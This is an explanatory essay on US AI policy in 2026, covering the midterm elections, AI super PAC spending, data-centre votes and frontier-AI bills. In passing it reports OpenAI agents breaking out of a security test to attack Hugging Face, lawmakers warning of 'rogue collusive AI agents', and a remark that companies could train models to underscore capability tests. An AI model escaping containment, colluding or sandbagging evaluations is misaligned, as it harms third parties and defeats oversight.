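Lennard (2026) renewed the charge in September in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, just after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because people of all political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She thinks that even if the executives sincerely fear extinction, talking about it lets them avoid answering for harms that have already happened. Swoboda and colleagues had found that companies were also openly concerned about immediate harms, at least those that could damage their brands.

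In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

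People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated it as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller rise may be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

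The only sign that the extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where they lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false, and accuses critics of making such claims too readily. Its conclusion goes too far, because survey respondents can give both dangers the highest rating, while a Senate committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential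 plans for governing AI have made well-documented harms less visible.

Nobody has run an equivalent test on lawmakers. Extinction doesn't appear to have crowded out other subjects in the hearings of 2023 and 2024, or in the week of Lennard's article. That week, while members of Congress were alarmed about extinction, Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a bill about data centres, one of the subjects Lennard feared people would forget. He showed no sign of planning anything broader.

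### The advocates' dispute over what to say

People who want Congress to prevent an existential catastrophe disagree about whether to mention it. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, argues that preventing superintelligence will require large sacrifices, which governments will make only if their leaders understand why. A senator who supports testing AI models because he is worried about deepfakes may lose interest once deepfakes are no longer a problem. ControlAI therefore won't support measures that don't reduce the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. García Martínez also thinks advocates should give everyone the same message, because politicians will stop trusting advocates they catch changing it.

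Trippenbach and colleagues would start with concerns about jobs and children, then move on to broader risks. They hope that anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to independent audits, testing before release and protection for whistleblowers, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that it might lead only to age limits. Unlike an age limit, a law requiring outside testing creates a staff of testers who could later look for signs of loss of control.

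The best example of this approach working is the Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, in which concern for children and musicians also protected state laws on frontier models. Campaigners used similar arguments in 2026 when they asked House Democrats to oppose preemption, calling for safeguards for children, protection for workers and limits on data centres (ARI, *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI commission to oppose preemption*).

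Cyberattacks are a third way to get policymakers' attention, especially since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. But some advocates complain that policymakers now worry about the wrong risks. In their experience, Mythos led officials to take hacking seriously, but not other AI risks. They partly blame their own side, because many safety groups discuss extinction freely in private but leave it out of what they publish. One advocate says that about ten groups named no specific danger in a joint submission to an international consultation, because they feared that officials who disagreed would dismiss the rest of the submission.

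The House members' letter about Mythos partly supports this complaint, because it left out extinction. But it did cover AI that could help build its successor, so starting with cybersecurity didn't entirely exclude the larger risks. Whether hacking is the wrong risk to start with also depends on how likely the others are. An official who has seen AI break into computers and thinks extinction very unlikely has good reason to deal with hacking first.

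Campaigners could use different messages for different audiences, since lawmakers have time for a briefing and most voters don't. This could backfire, because critics already accuse the safety movement's donors of hiding their real aims, and a group that talked to senators about extinction and to parents about chatbots would give those critics evidence. A campaign could test which message works better on Congress by choosing at random which offices hear about extinction and which hear about cyberattacks, then comparing what the members do over the following year. Political scientists have run trials like this with legislators on other subjects.

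## Do voters and campaign money reward action on AI risk?

A voter can believe that AI is dangerous, want Congress to regulate it, and still choose a candidate because of the price of groceries. Political scientists therefore distinguish people's stated opinions on an issue from its salience, the weight they give it relative to other issues. In the November 2026 elections, AI was for the first time prominent enough that it might have changed results, and groups on both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily.

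### What voters favour and what decides their votes

Most Americans favour regulating AI. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

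AI does much worse when pollsters make people choose between issues. In October 2026, after weeks of public warnings about extinction, only 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

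In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Larger shares said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Since several issues each got more than half, voters must have been able to pick more than one, and those who picked AI could still have based their decision on another issue. The poll can therefore be consistent with AI's low rankings.

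Most Republicans who voted in the 2026 elections opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

None of these questions was about extinction or loss of control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at a Newsweek event that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". A voter who feels this way might tell a pollster that people are losing control of AI, meaning that technology companies have too much power or that their boss might replace them with software. AI researchers use the same words to describe a system that people can't shut down.

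### How money can make politicians care

Campaign money can make politicians care about an issue that few voters think about. A super PAC that opposes AI regulation can run advertisements about crime or taxes against one senator who supported regulation, and other senators will take note. It doesn't have to convince anyone in the senator's state that regulation is bad. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024.

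AI investors followed Fairshake's example. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a political network that favors light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, called Think Big, and one for Republicans, called American Mission.

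Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Public First's backers think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for frontier developers, according to *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy (Gage, 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in the network and stipulated that its donations there could not be spent on elections. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own, and some of its researchers gave money to the network's super PACs. Public First has an arm for each party because it wants both to support regulation.

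Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focused on defeating the industry's allies. Guardrails Alliance, which says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", gets its funding from technology workers and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage calls both groups populist because they object less to the technology than to the people who control it.

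Most of the advertisements bought with the AI money didn't mention AI. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that researchers had catalogued more than 175 of them, and that most were about other issues. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, lists health care, the cost of living and corruption as the usual subjects. The buyers apparently thought that AI was a poor way to win votes, even though it was their reason for spending.

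Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

### Alex Bores's primary

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. In an early advertisement, the group's allies warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

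Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. That was more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. This total is slightly higher than Sledge's, perhaps because it includes money from Public First's allies. On 22 June, shortly before the vote, WYSU (2026) had reported a total of just over $15 million.

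Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, also campaigned on AI safety, and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future therefore helped to defeat the law's author but did not get an opponent of the law elected. Because both leading candidates supported AI safety, the result is weak evidence about whether voters reward that support.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the attacks backfired. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but outside groups also spent nearly twice as much for Bores as against him, and $15 million of favorable advertising can raise a little-known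 candidate's support without any backlash.

The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, made AI safety part of his campaign and still won his race for the state senate, according to a news report that Encode AI reposted.

Both networks did well in their other primaries. By summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections. Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost, according to a CNBC report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. These records are less impressive than they look, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. White found that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

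### The November results

Leading the Future became much more cautious after June. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman also withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

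The Leading the Future network spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Candidates backed by Leading the Future also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

Gage concludes that the industry's network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. This depends on how you classify Florida's 25th district, which Gage lists separately from the network's safe seats. The network backed the winner there, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, while the other network, Public First, supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

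Party explains most of Public First's results too. Gage names four Democrats it backed who won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier models. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, and Public First can't take much credit for his win, since the crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million attacking his opponent.

The two populist groups have the most striking record, because all ten candidates they attacked lost. Tomorrow Together attacked six and Guardrails Alliance five, with both attacking Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. But nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from them, and by the morning after the election had gained seven Senate seats for a total of 54, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Republican losses can't explain the defeat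 of the tenth candidate, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is very little evidence.

Republicans had many other reasons to lose. Most voters were exhausted and exasperated by President Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which draws on an Associated Press survey in all 50 states. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reported that voters cared most about the economy and strongly preferred the Democrats on it.

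Newsweek tried to measure AI's part in the election by rating every member of Congress on a scale from 1, for an AI sceptic, to 5, for an AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day, 13 were boosters. But boosters may have been at least as common among the Republicans who kept their seats, since the average Republican leaned towards the booster side on data centres. The 13 losses therefore don't show that boosters were more likely to lose. In the ratings, the parties differed little on AI safety, regulation, jobs or national security, so a voter who cared about safety had little reason to prefer either one.

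There is some evidence that attacking data centres didn't help Democrats much. Those who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Democrats gained nothing because Republicans had turned against data centres as well. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

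### How much did the groups spend?

News reports gave totals for AI money in the elections ranging from $48 million to $250 million, mostly because they counted different things.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $185 million | Money that AI companies and their investors put into political committees by June, spent or not | *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* |
| $140 million | The size of Leading the Future's network in August | Arizona Capitol Times |
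| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in primaries | Sledge |
| $48 million | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors up to mid-October | Curi |
| $72.3 million | Independent spending by AI super PACs on both sides up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs combined | White |

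White's $250 million includes $170 million from crypto groups. The remaining $80 million is close to Stan's $79 million, which comes from White's database. Gage's slightly lower total comes from the newsletter Transformer's tracker, which probably counts a slightly different set of groups.

The published totals don't account for all of Leading the Future's $140 million, even though some of it went to state elections and some may have been promises, like Brockman's second donation. In Transformer's figures, all the industry's super PACs together spent only $27.9 million on federal races, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end.

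The groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, according to the same figures, about 60% more than the industry. James Q. Wilson's theory of regulation would predict the opposite, though many of these groups' donors work for AI companies. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi he gave because he feared that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten politicians into silence, as he thought crypto money had in 2024.

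### The vote against data centres

Local ballots had the clearest results on AI. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of the 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for data centres and other projects. Reason magazine, writing the day after the election, counted two exceptions. Almost half the contests were in Ohio.

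Places usually hold such votes because somebody has already organised against a project, so the results exaggerate national opposition. But the national polls also found large majorities against having a data centre nearby. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the Newsweek event that Republican and Democratic areas voted much the same way.

In bigger races, Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had held for years, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group, published a poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in the most competitive places (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). That advantage doesn't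 show that the issue won Democrats votes.

People who oppose data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water and damage to the environment. In Cygnal's focus groups, some participants called the buildings "soulless" places where nobody works, and some seemed to think the companies would use them for surveillance. Persily believes wider anxiety about AI strengthens the opposition, and warnings of extinction may have added to that anxiety. But politicians can deal with every one of these complaints without making AI safer. If they made developers pay for new power lines or moved a data centre to another county, its owner could still train the same model.

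A national ban on new data centres, by contrast, might slow AI development. Mamo, who advises Democrats, opposes such a ban because some parts of the country want the investment.

### Is there now an electoral reason to act on extinction?

There is little sign that a member of Congress would gain votes by acting specifically on the risk of extinction. About 250,000 people vote in an average House district in a midterm election. If AI were the deciding issue for 1% of them, as in Cygnal's poll, that would be 2,500 people, enough to change only a very close race. Some of these voters would be thinking of their electricity bills or jobs, and others would have voted the same way anyway. If one in ten cared mainly about extinction, which is only a guess, the number would fall to 250.

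Primaries in safe seats may be an exception. Fewer people vote in them and the candidates agree about most things, so a subject few voters care about can help one candidate stand out. Bores and Lasher both thought AI safety was worth campaigning on in Manhattan. Wiener's work on AI at least didn't keep him from winning in San Francisco. Most members of Congress represent places less interested in AI than Manhattan or San Francisco.

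The elections changed the risks of acting more than the rewards. Before 2026, a member who supported strict AI rules could reasonably fear what had happened to Sherrod Brown. Brown has since won back a seat in the Senate despite $64 million of crypto spending against him, and Leading the Future has lost the competitive general-election race on which it spent the most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A member who already believes in the danger now has less to fear from speaking about it, and can hope for help from Public First.

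That depends on politicians believing that voters punished the industry's allies because of AI. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi before the election that it would test whether candidates who took industry money lost and whether people saw the money as a central reason. A Republican who lost in 2026 can blame Trump instead. Leading the Future says it will return in 2028, when there may be no Democratic wave to help its opponents.

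## What put extinction on Congress's agenda in September 2026, and why has no law followed?

Eight weeks before the November elections, a researcher who had just left Anthropic announced that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. By early December members had drafted three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, but Congress had passed none of them.

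### From Mythos to Coxon

The lead-up began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted who could use it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote that news of Mythos's hacking skills motivated her to join him, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group. In early June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On 23 July they introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. As the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

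That same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face. By 24 August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

On 3 September Bernie Sanders announced a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He also repeated his demand for a pause in advanced AI development. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

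Jacob Coxon posted his warning on X on Tuesday 8 September. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years, and Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

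"Could" covers a wide range of probabilities. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) put Hubinger's personal estimate above 10% within a decade and reported that he considered current models low-risk. That estimate is frightening, but someone who read only the posts might have thought he expected extinction.

Solender reported on 11 September that the members who called for action were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, but he didn't give an exact count. Even sixty would be only one in nine members of Congress, though three times as many as the LessWrong survey had found taking AGI seriously in January. They also wanted different things. Sanders wanted a ban, while Nathaniel Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, started a caucus for small AI businesses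 that would also work on a federal framework.

### Why did this warning work when the 2023 statement had not?

Congress reacted more strongly to Coxon than to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, even though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement. This may be because Coxon had just given up his shares. In 2023 many people suspected chief executives of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would shut out their rivals, and it was harder to suspect Coxon of that.

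But other insiders had made sacrifices before, and Congress did not react to their warnings as it did to Coxon's. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed human extinction among the risks of AI in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his equity as a result.

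But by 2026, AI agents had done something resembling what the warnings described, and members of Congress gave this as a reason for acting. A week after Coxon's post, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that swarms of AI agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Sanders had cited the Hugging Face attack five days before Coxon spoke. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

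The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because weeks passed between the break-in and the surge of attention, and most politicians were still focused on other subjects on 4 September. Congress is usually away in August, which probably explains part of the delay. The incidents may also have contributed indirectly by making Coxon more believable, since a member who had read about Hugging Face in July had less reason to dismiss him in September.

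Advocates had been raising the issue long before Coxon's post. Schiff said he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years", and wasn't sure that everyone else in Congress had. ControlAI had been briefing members and staff for more than a year. Several pairs of legislators also had bills ready before the post, so a member who wanted to respond could endorse one the same day. On 16 September, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, sent senators a letter from a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signers called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". Organisations like these don't usually agree on such wording within eight days unless some groundwork has already been done. But years of advocacy don't explain why the surge came that week.

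The election gave Democrats a reason to speak up. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing the last four years", although Democrats controlled the Senate for the first two of those years. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said everyone wanted regulation, including the industry, and that Speaker Mike Johnson didn't care. But the election probably wasn't the main reason for the alarm, because members released the two strongest bills a month after it, and the handful of Republicans who joined in had little to gain from embarrassing their own leaders.

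AI had also improved a great deal since 2023. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement, GPT-4 was less than three months old, and an official who tried it would have found that it often made mistakes. Coxon wrote five days after OpenAI's president suggested that the company might have built AGI.

Most likely, better models and real incidents made the danger believable, advocates had proposals ready, and Coxon's post gave everybody a reason to speak in the same week. These causes came so close together that they are hard to separate. Further resignations without new incidents would be a good test. If they attract little attention, Coxon's resignation probably mattered less than what the agents did in July.

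### What stopped a vote before the election?

When Coxon posted his warning, the House had four days left in session before the election. It then went into a six-week recess. Johnson gave floor time to a bill about data centres and signalled that the House would do nothing else on AI before the recess.

A longer session might not have helped much. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was still at an earlier stage, as the Speaker had referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

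Senate leaders were more open to a bill but no nearer to a vote. The majority leader, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was working on one with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill built on an earlier one about AI innovation and accountability, but they had not released its text. Thune told reporters on 15 September that they would see whether it got "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, said he didn't see a solution ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch that day had not covered AI regulation in depth.

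Republicans then held 53 Senate seats, so even a bill they all supported would have needed seven Democrats to reach sixty votes. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was considering a session on AI but wondered whether the two parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the negotiations on the Thune–Klobuchar bill. Three weeks later, she set out her own six principles for governing frontier AI in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

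Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Ted Lieu privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. A select committee would give a few members time to learn the subject. It would also save work for everybody else, which is why the senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported the idea. Members of existing committees complained privately that a new committee might take over some of their subjects.

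Select committees usually can't send bills to the floor, so this one could write laws only if the House gave it unusual powers. Otherwise, it could hold hearings and publish recommendations, as the House committee on China does, but other committees would still control the bills. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided by 11 September whether to create the committee. Most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance of being created.

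Even with more time and a willing Speaker, Congress would have had no agreed text to vote on. The coalition that wrote to senators insisted on binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, but the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. He also feared that if Congress passed a weak law, it would lose interest in the subject and not pass a stronger one.

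President Trump's opposition made passing a law harder, particularly for Republicans, who were in the middle of a campaign. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and no AI safety bill was close to having that much support.

Three months without a law is not unusual, even after a real crisis. Solender points out that Congress passed several large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. But the House didn't pass the infrastructure bill until November 2021, and the semiconductor bill took until July 2022. The gun law of June 2022 came only a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, whereas nobody had died at Hugging Face.

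### What would the bills require?

Calculations used in any substantial later modification of a model count towards the original FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal also set a computing threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the most useful comparison of the newer proposals.

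| Proposal | What it would require | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original version (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | Public safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Oversee the developers, mainly through what they disclose | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model | Released in November, with no Republican sponsor |
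| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Republican; Blumenthal, Democrat) | Testing by the Energy Department for dangers that include loss of control | Keep an untested model off the market | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat; Moran, Republican) | A switch that lets a person shut the model down | Order a shutdown through the Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House |
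| Sanders–Casar bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Police the industry through a new Cabinet department | Unveiled on 23 September |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, Democrat) | Government approval before release, with testing by independent organisations | Refuse approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats; Maloy, Republican) | Government safety standards, and testing by officials placed inside the companies | Block a model and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

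Every one of these bills would expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The proposals would have affected the break-in at Hugging Face differently. OpenAI had not released the agents to customers, so a rule that applies only at release, such as the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act, would not have covered them. Incident reporting under the original FRONTIER Act would have informed the government afterwards. A kill switch would have helped once somebody noticed the attack, if it could stop more than a thousand agents at once. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. An accident could still happen during that testing, so Subramanyam wanted separate rules on containment.

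The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have sued under such a rule, though liability can't deter a company from risking extinction.

Two of the proposals could limit how far or how fast AI advances. Sanders would ban superintelligence and have the government work with other countries to prevent it everywhere. He defines it as an artificial mind that is smarter than any human and can operate beyond our control, but a regulator would need to recognise such a system before anyone had built it. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human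 oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

Such limits would be hard to write well. A cap on capabilities needs a measure of capability, and companies could train their models to score lower on whichever tests the centre chose. A cap on computing power is easier to check, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. A requirement for human oversight depends on what counts as oversight, since an engineer who approves a thousand AI-written changes a day may not understand any of them.

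The SAFE AI Act would also delay most of its measures for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If the president signed the act in March 2027, its ordinary rules would start in September 2028, leaving little more than a year before 2030. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem. But agencies need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and someone who doubts that superintelligence is near would have no reason to hurry them.

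None of the three newest proposals overrides stronger state laws, which would have been surprising a year earlier. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, likes that Utah could set its own safeguards. But overriding state laws was Obernolte's original aim, and he has not joined Trahan on the revised FRONTIER Act, though she says they are still talking. Dropping that aim may have won over safety advocates and driven away the bill's main Republican supporter.

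### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after his post about a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Despite its name, the accord isn't limited to AI far more capable than people. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

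The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Under a voluntary agreement, the government can't fine a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. Banks and manufacturers choose and pay the accountants who check their books too, but the law sets what those accountants must examine and punishes them for hiding what they find. The coalition that wrote to senators two weeks before the accord had already objected to relying on voluntary promises, which it said "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

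The administration may have more control than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, says OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in the summer at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration gave the "green light" in July. The think tank argues that OpenAI had learned from seeing the government use export controls against Anthropic. On this account, the United States already has a form of licensing, but no statute that says what a company must do to get approval. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's MONITOR Act as a way to formalize the current approach.

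So a president who opposes regulation has been deciding when companies may release their most powerful models. An informal system can move faster than a statute, and officials can adapt it as models change. It also lets officials favour companies they like, and a company that thinks it has been treated unfairly has no rules to cite. The next president could drop the arrangement.

The accord could replace a law or prepare for one, depending on how members of Congress use it. A member who agrees with Johnson that companies can police themselves can now point to a signed agreement and wait to see how it works. But Thom Tillis wanted the industry to develop its own rules first so that Congress could write some of them into law, and the accord could provide those rules. Both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to check models. If six companies hire auditors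 this month, those organisations will have some experience by the time Congress votes.

In the closest precedent, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in July 2023, including one to let outside experts test their models. Biden issued an executive order on AI three months later. Congress never turned the commitments into law, and the order lasted until Trump took office.

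### The prospects for a law in 2027

The morning after the elections, Hashim forecast in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected the bill to set tough safety standards and require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats had made AI a priority, and he thought they might have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, so they would need only four Republican senators to reach sixty votes. He also thought members had less to fear from the industry's super PACs after those groups did poorly.

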